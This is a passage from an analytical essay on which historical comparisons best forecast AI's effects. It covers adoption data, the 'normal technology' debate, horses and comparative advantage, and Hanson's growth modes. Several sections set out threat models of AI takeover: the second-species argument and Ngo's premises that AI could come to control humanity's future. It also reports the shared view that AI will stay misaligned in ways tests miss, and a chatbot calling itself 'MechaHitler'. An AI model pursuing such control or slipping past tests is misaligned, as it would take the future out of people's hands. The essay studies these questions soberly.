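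The second number in the formula depends on the choice of reference class. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building a system with the wages it would save. That figure seems reasonable if AI spreads like electricity, but much too low if it spreads like smartphones. Raising it to 80% gives a gain of 2.3% over the decade, and raising it to 100% gives only 2.9%. Faster adoption can therefore quadruple Acemoglu's estimate, but the result is still far below Goldman Sachs's. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how much work AI can do and how much it saves, which the history of electricity doesn't help resolve.

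The formula also holds the organisation of work fixed, but most of the gains from electric motors came from reorganising work. Someone who believes AI is like electricity could therefore accept Acemoglu's figure for the first ten years and still expect large gains in the third decade.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential use of this reference class in the AI risk debate is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species.

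Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the steps between a better AI model and an effect on the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. Each step has its own speed limit, and faster progress at the first step does not remove the limits on the others. The limits are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A more ambitious tool, for detecting sepsis in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked accurate in testing but was of little use in practice.

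Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophe builds on this. They hold that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. If deployment is slow, companies, regulators and courts have many chances to notice and correct problems. A system must also do well at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

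Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements all but ruled out an impact. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more measurement won't remove it.

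In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept either without the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't overcome the barriers to its spread, and the safety argument is that people can keep AI under control even if nobody works out how to align it. Many of the business strategists they spoke to had accepted the economic argument.

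### The reply from the AI 2027 group

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The group replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

Its main objection is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than the cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but the group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an update, and millions of people kept using it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used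 AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The group's scenario depends mostly on three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use AI, and can use a new model the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it needs a separate analysis. Average adoption speed is the right figure for forecasting productivity, but a catastrophe might need only one careless adopter with a very capable system. So the two sides could agree about how fast AI will reach the average office and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

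*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the use of general-purpose technologies as a reference class for AI. It accepts that such technologies take time to reshape economies, but argues that a slow response is evidence about institutions and not about the technology. Earlier technologies helped people carry out their own decisions, while AI can make some of those decisions for them. The essay also objects that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those of the past. This is a good objection to relying on the reference class alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor also give causes for the delays, so a critic has to explain why those causes will no longer apply.

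### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both groups signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI is a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people will probably be able to switch to another. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and spread within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. The choice of reference class therefore depends on when one expects strong AGI to arrive. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan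 and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Some of the shared forecasts were too cautious. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had already cast doubt on that by November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would not see this as damaging to their view, which concerns the effects of AI and not its abilities. They have written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of that view, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

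Both sides also agreed that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. This is a large concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a paperclip robot would be harmless because it would fail an early test. A system that behaves well in small jobs but badly in large ones would pass such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on other defences, such as monitoring, limiting what a system can reach, and refusing to give any AI enough power to cause a catastrophe. Governments and companies might not follow that last policy.

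### How fast AI has spread

Current adoption data can test the economic half of the argument. Far more people have tried AI than had tried earlier technologies the same length of time after their release. About 45% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of Bick and colleagues' survey. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the first mass-market models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free.

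How much people use AI is a better guide to its economic effect. The table combines data from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey, with census figures for businesses from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
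| Share of work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (2026) |
| Share of work hours that AI saved | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% (2026) |
| Businesses using AI for any purpose | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, but about 41% of workers did. The first figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and people often use AI without their employer's involvement. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% by October 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but the data come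 from the payments firm Ramp, whose customers aren't a cross-section of American business.

Few of these users rely on AI heavily. Half of American employees used it at work in February 2026, but only 13% used it daily, according to a Gallup poll reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Bick and colleagues found that at most 70% of the people who do any given task use AI for it, and call adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the census survey that Tabarrok (2026) describes in *AI and Employment*, 95.7% of businesses said last winter that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

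First use has spread much faster than it did for electricity, and the reorganisation of work has barely begun. This is what the class predicts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast has held up well so far. But the early years of a much faster change would look the same. If the share of work hours in which AI helps keeps rising in a straight line from the two figures in the table, it will reach half in about 35 years. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest in the middle, and a standard curve of that kind through the same two points reaches half in about ten years. Two points are too few to show which projection is right. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen with experience.

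The figures for time saved are also a problem for Acemoglu's forecast. If workers turned all of the 2.2% of hours saved into extra output, total factor productivity would rise by about 1.3%, since labour accounts for roughly 60% of costs. That is nearly twice what he forecast for the whole decade. His forecast may still hold, since most executives have noticed no gain, but only if workers overestimate the time they save or don't use it to produce more, for example by taking longer breaks.

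### Inventions that speed up invention

AI may also belong to the class of methods of invention, which points towards much faster change. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because crossing inbred lines gave breeders a way to make new varieties for each region. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). One of their examples is the lens, which people bought as spectacles but which also made possible the microscope and the telescope, and with them whole fields of science. They argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They found, in publications and patents from 1990 to 2015, that machine learning research had shifted since about 2009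 towards applications in other fields.

This difference matters for growth because a technology that makes existing work cheaper raises productivity once, by an amount like Acemoglu's 0.7%, while one that makes research more productive raises the rate at which productivity grows. If new ideas added 1% a year to productivity and AI doubled the flow of ideas, productivity would be about 10% higher after a decade than without AI. Those ideas would still have to become products and spread, so some of the delay David describes would apply.

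The past members of this class don't show explosive change either. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, and doctors took about two centuries to accept that they cause disease. Scientists have used computers since the 1940s, and productivity in rich countries has not grown faster as a result, apart from a decade or so around 2000. The argument for speed rests on a mechanism instead. A microscope or a computer sped up part of a scientist's work and left people to do the rest. If AI does a share s of research work k times faster, the whole of research speeds up by

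1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does half the work of research 100 times faster than people, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90% of the work, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. Nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. This is why the two groups could agree that automating part of AI research would bring only a modest speed-up. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will take over the last tasks too, and that each generation of AI would help to build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of those tasks need experiments on people and organisations, which more computing power cannot speed up.

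The early evidence favoured the slower view. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team judged that AI had been progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario but had sped up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. The strongest evidence for the faster view comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a result as soon as it is written. By contrast, a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of trials in patients.

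## Horses, migrants and rival species

Steam engines, electric motors and microscopes changed people's work, but people were always the ones using them. Some economists and forecasters instead compare AI with newcomers that took over others' work or territory, and humans with those they displaced.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses several times between the 1960s and the 1980s. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as tractors had made horses less important in farming and then replaced them entirely.

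*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, and three million in 1960. *You are not a horse* (2026), an essay by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, puts the peak at 27.3 million in 1920. On either count the number fell by more than 85%.

Before that, horses had benefited from new technology. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, describes what happened in England. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But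 passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Until 1900, the history of horses resembled the reassuring history of automation for workers. Demand for horses grew, and new tasks replaced the old ones. A forecaster in 1900 who looked up how earlier machines had affected horses would have found a base rate of zero for lasting collapse in demand. Laplace's rule, with canals, railways and the telegraph as three trials without a collapse, would have given a 20% chance that the next machine would cause one.

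The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did, but the change took decades. Early tractors were too big to weed between rows of growing crops, and the first tractor that could do both this and general farm work went on sale in 1924. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) show in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the engine also reduced the need for human labour. Tractors, cars and trucks saved farmers time and meant they had to grow less feed, which together saved labour equal to about 24% of what American farms used in 1944.

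The horse comparison is only an analogy, but it shows that a long run of good outcomes can end when a machine becomes a general substitute. Leontief's forecast has failed so far. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to support it, but has mostly stayed far below that since.

### Owning, voting and spending

Leontief (1979) acknowledged in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. American factory workers had already used some of the gains from machinery to work less. Their average week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which spread the available work among more people, but then it stopped falling. Leontief wanted the government to get hours falling again and to support the incomes of people who worked less.

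Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital, and that they can revolt if politics fails them. A country could tax the owners of robots and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money ($1,884 each in 2014). In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but they expect most people to be much better off because they have other income, such as returns on investments. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, so they have a stake in this view.

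But most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth. Suppose that half now receives 15% of national income, mostly as wages. If all income came from capital, its share would fall to 5%, and the economy would have to triple in size for its income to stay the same. Redistribution could make up the loss, but that depends on voters keeping their influence once the economy no longer needs their work.

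People's ability to own property and vote affects who gets the income, but not whether anyone wants to hire them, so it is a stronger argument against a forecast of poverty than against a forecast of unemployment. Spending does affect hiring, because people, unlike horses, choose what to buy and often want a person to provide it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the examples of actors, coaches, teachers and therapists, and consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to last. They reject the more common argument that human work will last because human wants are unlimited, since demand for transport also grew enormously without preserving work for horses.

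Albrecht's larger argument is that when AI makes something cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and they have tended to spend them on services, which employ many people. For human work to disappear, every product would have to lose all the labour in its supply chain. If AI did all the work in 85% of the economy, and human labour accounted for at least 30% of the value of the rest, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

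That floor is lower than it sounds. Workers now receive roughly 60% of income, so the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold before a 4.5% share was worth as much in total as their share is now. That would take 27 years at 10% annual growth and about 130 years at 2%. Zero is also an odd standard for the horse outcome, since the United States still had three million horses in 1960 and has around seven million today, most kept for sport and pleasure.

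Albrecht gives particular weight to the economist Philip Trammell's objection that, even if people always value human work, AI will keep inventing new things that compete for their money. The original Coca-Cola once had about half of the American soda market, and has less than a fifth now that there are so many other drinks. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every human service at once. That would have to happen for human work to disappear completely, but wages could fall severely without it.

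### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists most often reply to the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage. People gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to produce, even if somebody else is better at everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the principle "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform". This leaves open how much those tasks will pay.

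Suppose a worker and an AI system can both write reports and answer customers' calls.

| | Reports per hour | Calls per hour | Reports given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| AI system | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The AI is far better at both answering calls and writing reports, but the worker gives up less report writing for each call, so she should answer calls. In an hour she handles four calls, which would have taken the AI a fiftieth of an hour. In that time the AI can write two reports, while she could have written only one in her hour. Both sides gain, as the principle of comparative advantage predicts.

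But no employer will pay her more than the value of the AI time she saves. If an hour of her work saves a fiftieth of an hour of AI time, and AI time costs $50 an hour, she can earn at most $1 an hour. If she needs $12 an hour to live on, she can't live on this job, though it is the best one available, unless AI time costs at least $600 an hour. Where the minimum wage is above $1, nobody could legally hire her at that rate, so she would be unemployed. *Learning more from horse employment history* makes the same point with a horse that has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer keeps the horse only if the extra work is worth more than its upkeep.

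A defender of comparative advantage can reply that her $1 an hour might buy a lot. Suppose that before AI she earned $20 an hour from calls at $5 each, and a report cost $20. An hour's pay then bought four calls or one report. With AI, a call costs 25 cents and a report 50 cents, so an hour's pay buys four calls or two reports. Her pay therefore buys at least as much of what AI can make as it did before. But if her room still costs $100 a week, she has to work 100 hours to pay for it instead of five.

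Restrepo (2025) works this out in a formal model in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, who developed the task model of automation with Acemoglu, also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. In the model, AI can do all work given enough computing power, and wages end up no higher than the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before. This is because workers who moved to a zone without AI and worked as before would produce as much as they once earned. If that were more than they earn now, setting up such a zone would raise the economy's output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its workers efficiently.

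The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the economy also needs limited land or energy, the people in the zone have to compete with AI for them, and total wages can fall. Restrepo doubts the damage would be large, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people own the land. But the poorer half of the population owns little of it. Even under the proof's assumption, labour's share of income tends towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in that future output would barely change. Workers could then gain little by striking.

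AI might not have to be better than people to lower their pay. In a market simulated in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that matches average human ability leaves all 14 human workers in a job but cuts specialists' wages by 30% and their coordinators' wages by 46%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep an advantage for a time in checking AI's work, deciding what it should aim for and handling situations where nobody knows the odds, but it describes the third of these advantages as "strictly provisional".

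### Robots as immigrants

Immigration provides many more cases to learn from than horses do, and economists have spent decades measuring what happens to pay when new workers arrive. In their 2019 paper "From Immigrants to Robots", George Borjas and Richard Freeman compared the effects of robots with those of immigrants. They found that each additional industrial robot in an American industry lowered wages and employment there by about as much as two or three additional workers would. Robots were still too few to have done much damage to the overall labour market, but Borjas and Freeman warned that this could change if the number of robots kept growing exponentially.

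The immigration record is fairly reassuring. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and Miami's workforce grew by about 7% within months. David Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of other workers in the city. George Borjas later re-examined the data and concluded that wages had fallen by at least 10% for men without a high school diploma, a conclusion other economists dispute. Immigrants from the former Soviet Union added about 12% to Israel's population in the early 1990s, and Rachel Friedberg found no clear harm to Israeli workers' pay. One of the more pessimistic estimates is from Borjas, who calculated in 2003 that a 10% increase in the number of workers with a given level of education and experience lowers their pay by 3% to 4%.

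Immigration does little to lower average pay, for reasons that apply only partly to AI. Immigrants spend their wages, which creates work for others, whereas the money a company pays for AI goes to the AI's owners and suppliers. Immigrants often do different jobs from native workers, which is also true of AI so far. Businesses invest in new offices and equipment for immigrants, but much of the investment in AI pays for the AI itself. Unlike AI, immigrants need food and housing, so they can't work for $1 an hour for long.

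The most important difference between immigration and AI is scale. An economist could use Borjas's estimate if AI added the equivalent of 10% more accountants. It would be much less useful if AI did the work of ten times as many, because nobody has observed immigration on that scale. The immigration class is therefore most useful for the next few years, in occupations where AI does part of the work.

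### The gorilla problem

People who fear an existential catastrophe from AI use a comparison in which the newcomer takes control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the moral as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

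AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page on a research group's wiki, sets out the reasoning in three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because they have greater cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with greater abilities appears, humans will lose control, and the future will lose most of its value.
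3. AI will be that species.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone. Great ability gives an agent control only if it acts on the world, and that control is a disaster for others only if the agent wants the wrong things. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) adds these missing premises. In Ngo's version of the argument, people will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are, it will act independently in pursuit of large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and it will end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that people will build such AI, and least confident that it will have large-scale goals of its own.

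The conclusion requires all four claims, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 66%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%. Ngo doesn't offer numbers like these. A forecaster who estimates the claims one at a time is taking the inside view, and uses the history of other species only as support for some of the steps.

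### What happened to the other species

The worried side in the structured debate of 2023 treated the record of other species as a starting point. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that this side pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Biologists have counted these losses, and the result depends heavily on which species a forecaster includes. The continental figures in the table are rounded from 2004 estimates by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, for genera (groups of closely related species) whose members weighed more than about 44 kg.

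| Animals that lived alongside modern humans | What happened |
|---|---|
| Large mammals in Australia | nearly 90% of genera died out |
| Large mammals in South America | about 80% died out |
| Large mammals in North America | about 70% died out |
| Large mammals in Africa | about 20% died out |
| All mammal species since 1500 | between 1% and 2% died out |
| The other great apes | all seven species survive, all endangered |
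| Other kinds of human, such as Neanderthals | all died out |

A forecaster can therefore get a base rate of almost anything from 1% to 100% by choosing different groups of species that met humans. Reichenbach's rule favours a narrow class, but selecting species close to humans in intelligence gives both the great apes, none of which are extinct, and the Neanderthals, who are. Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa have inherited about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

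Scientists disagree about how much of the loss humans caused. The climate changed sharply at the end of the last ice age, around the time many large American mammals disappeared. The evidence from islands is clearer. Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, and all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries.

Salmon and Franklin would ask which features separated the survivors from the victims. Large animals that bred slowly were the most vulnerable, since hunters could easily kill them faster than they reproduced. Rats, pigeons and cockroaches have thrived in our cities. Humans are large and breed slowly, like mammoths, but they number more than eight billion and live in almost every climate, which makes them more like rats. Familiarity may also have helped. African animals evolved alongside humans for two million years, which is a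 common explanation for why more of them survived, while Australian animals had no experience of human hunters when people arrived. If so, people would be safer if AI became powerful gradually enough for them to adapt, but how fast it will spread is disputed.

The reference class also has to match the outcome being forecast. Nearly all species lost control to humans, but only a minority went extinct. Dogs number in the hundreds of millions, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, yet people decide where and how dogs live. The animal record therefore supports Ngo's conclusion, which concerns control of the future, better than it supports a forecast of extinction. To estimate the chance of extinction, a forecaster still has to say what the AI would do once it was in control.

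### Four objections and their replies

Most species that people wiped out died as a side effect of hunting or clearing land. Nobody set out to exterminate the moa. Sceptics can point out that AI doesn't eat meat or plant crops, so it has no reason to do the same to us. People who make the species argument reply that they mainly fear harm as a side effect, which doesn't require hatred. AI needs land and energy for its computers, and might take them from people as farmers took land from wolves. Land and energy are also the inputs that undermine Restrepo's reassurance about wages. The reply is fair, but it assumes an AI that wants resources on a huge scale and doesn't care who else needs them.

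A more serious objection is that AI has a different origin. Humans and moas evolved separately, and neither shaped the other. People design AI systems, train them on human writing and discard the ones that behave badly, which looks more like domestication. Ngo accepts that AI development isn't fully analogous to human evolution, but argues that the goals we train into AI will probably come out wrong, because human wishes are complicated and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are crude. Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to remain misaligned. If competing companies keep whichever systems earn the most, they also may not be selecting the most obedient ones.

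AI Impacts questions the first step of the argument, that greater intelligence leads to control. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but controls nothing. Intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities, in which case "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that the same reasoning would make "smarter than gorillas" meaningless too, and gorillas would then have nothing to fear from us. He has a point, because an entity can be ahead in enough of the abilities that matter without being ahead in all of them. But somebody still has to specify which abilities give control, and AI has so far been far more successful at proving theorems than at running businesses.

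Human power may also owe less to individual brains than to culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but started farming only about 12,000 years ago, so their brains alone did not give them cities or guns. This weakens the comparison with gorillas, since a single very clever AI would resemble a single very clever person. But culture could also give AI an advantage, because an AI begins with most of the written record of human culture, and copies of it can share whatever one of them learns. Ngo expects copying and learning between AIs to play an important part in their overtaking humans. But Ngo also credits human success partly to a drive to survive, and admits that the argument about AI's goals may rely too much on imagining that AI resembles people.

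### A substitute for nearly everything

The horse comparison and the species argument both depend on the newcomer being able to do nearly everything the incumbent can. Horses survived canals and railways because both still needed horses at either end of the journey. Gorillas have no skill that humans need to run the world. If AI continues to depend on people for some essential part of the work, employers will pay for that part, and people who can withhold it will keep some control.

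The history of tractors suggests a way to tell whether that dependence is ending. The number of horses gave little warning, since it kept rising for decades after the first cars. A farmer would have learned more by listing the jobs that only a horse could do and checking the list every few years. Forecasters can do the same for AI by recording which tasks people still do better or more cheaply, and how quickly that set is shrinking. This record is evidence about AI itself, so they can use it even if they disagree about the reference class.

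The horse and species arguments share a premise, but only the species argument also requires AI to have goals of its own. Tractors displaced horses without having goals, and wages could collapse in the same way with perfectly obedient AI, as long as computing is cheap and land is scarce. An AI that could do everything but had no goals of its own would leave people in charge, or at least the people who owned it. Someone can therefore consistently expect AI to be as bad for workers as the tractor was for horses and still think the chance of extinction is very small.

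## Past jumps in growth and the dispute over the outside view

Horses and gorillas are examples of what can happen to an incumbent when a more capable newcomer arrives. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks instead at how much faster the whole economy grew after each of the largest changes in history. The pattern implies that after the next such change, the economy could double every few weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expects a drastic change but rejects this way of forecasting it. Their argument over what counts as an outside view began in the 1990s, and other forecasters still debate it.

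### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which some quantity doubles at a steady interval. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a series of modes to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, these are in effect estimates of population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The paper adds the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

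| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | about 150 times | about five weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | about 270 times | about three weeks |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 57 times | about three months |

The last column divides today's doubling time by each past speed-up. Farming societies doubled about 270 times as fast as hunters (230,000 / 860). Today's doubling time of fifteen years is about 780 weeks, so another speed-up of that size would cut it to 780 / 270, or just under three weeks. An economy that doubles every three months is 16 times larger after a year, and one that doubles every three weeks is more than 100,000 times larger. The forecast depends on which past speed-up the next one resembles, and the table does not show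 which.

In 2010 Yudkowsky gave Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks, which is shorter than all three of these figures. That range comes from a second curve that Hanson fitted to the same data and preferred, which allows an old growth mode and a new one to overlap for a long time. On this fit, the change from farming to industry was only about half complete in 2020, so the 15-year doubling time mixes farming's slow rate with industry's full rate, which is a doubling every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

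A simpler curve, which adds the modes together, gives a much longer next doubling time. It fits the data well only with an extra mode between farming and industry, in which the economy doubles every 58 years. This splits the 57-fold speed-up into one of about 15 times and one of about 4 times. If either recurred, the next doubling time would be one year or four years, respectively. Hanson suspected that the extra mode was needed only because a simple sum can't describe a slow transition. Even so, his first public forecast, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), was a doubling time between one month and four years.

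The two curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. When Hanson refitted both to the data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold.

More recent growth also counts against the preferred curve. If the world was halfway to industry's full rate in 2020, output should have been growing by nearly 6% a year, but by the usual measures it has grown by about 3%. Hanson warned that the dates were less reliable than the growth rates, and the fit to the data before 1900 had put the halfway point at 2060. So industry's full rate could arrive later than the curve predicts, or it might not exist. Without it, the forecast is the table's three weeks to three months instead of one to two weeks.

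Hanson has mixed the two starting points. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and a present doubling time of 15 years, and concludes that the economy would soon double every week to every month. Those inputs give three weeks to three months. A range of roughly a week to a month requires a present doubling time of about six years.

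### What a few speed-ups can support

The early data are thin. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two population estimates drawn from genetic evidence. Brain size is not a measure of economic output, although comparing speed-ups instead of amounts does follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice to change the measure when cases look too different to compare. Even so, three speed-ups are too few to establish a base rate and can serve only as an analogy.

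*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, points out that the same history could be one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. Hanson tested a curve of that kind, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and it reached infinite output in 2004. Brian Holtz, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspected that people call the changes to farming and industry "phase shifts" to convince themselves that a simple law lies behind them. Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Life after work*, replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, so any long-range forecast needs some model.

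Erdil's reply supports a weaker claim than Hanson's. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* makes the weaker claim from what it calls an "ignorance perspective". Growth has sped up greatly over history, so someone who doesn't know why should give some probability to its happening again. This argument doesn't provide an estimate of how quickly the economy would double.

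In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argued that his model implies growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it reached the full speed of farming, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many people had proposed for 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds weigh against a sudden revolution, but they don't bear on whether a faster growth mode lies ahead. A commenter objected that Hanson's forecast of a change "within a century or so" was too vague to check, because by 2130 most people who had read it would be dead.

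His figures are precise, but in 2008 he estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### From growth to jobs and catastrophe

Hanson also proposed that machines able to do almost everything people do could cause the next speed-up. Most income pays for human labour, and population growth limits how fast the supply of labour can grow. Such machines would remove that limit, because factories could build them as fast as the economy needs them.

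Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, forwarded an essay by Hanson to a mailing list with an objection drawn from another of Hanson's essays. That other essay had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies, such as the computer, so a single technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth. The forwarded essay partly answers this, since computers left people with essential work to do and the machines it describes would not. But it doesn't explain how firms would reorganise so quickly, and slow reorganisation is what held back the electric motor.

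The same essay gives an imagined timetable in which growth is 6% a year in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Wages fall along with the price of machines, and people with no income except their pay could starve, while owners of shares in the machine-makers become very rich. Hanson argues that people who wait to see the change before they believe in it might have no time to find another income. On his model, several calm years after 2022 would be weak evidence about the 2040s.

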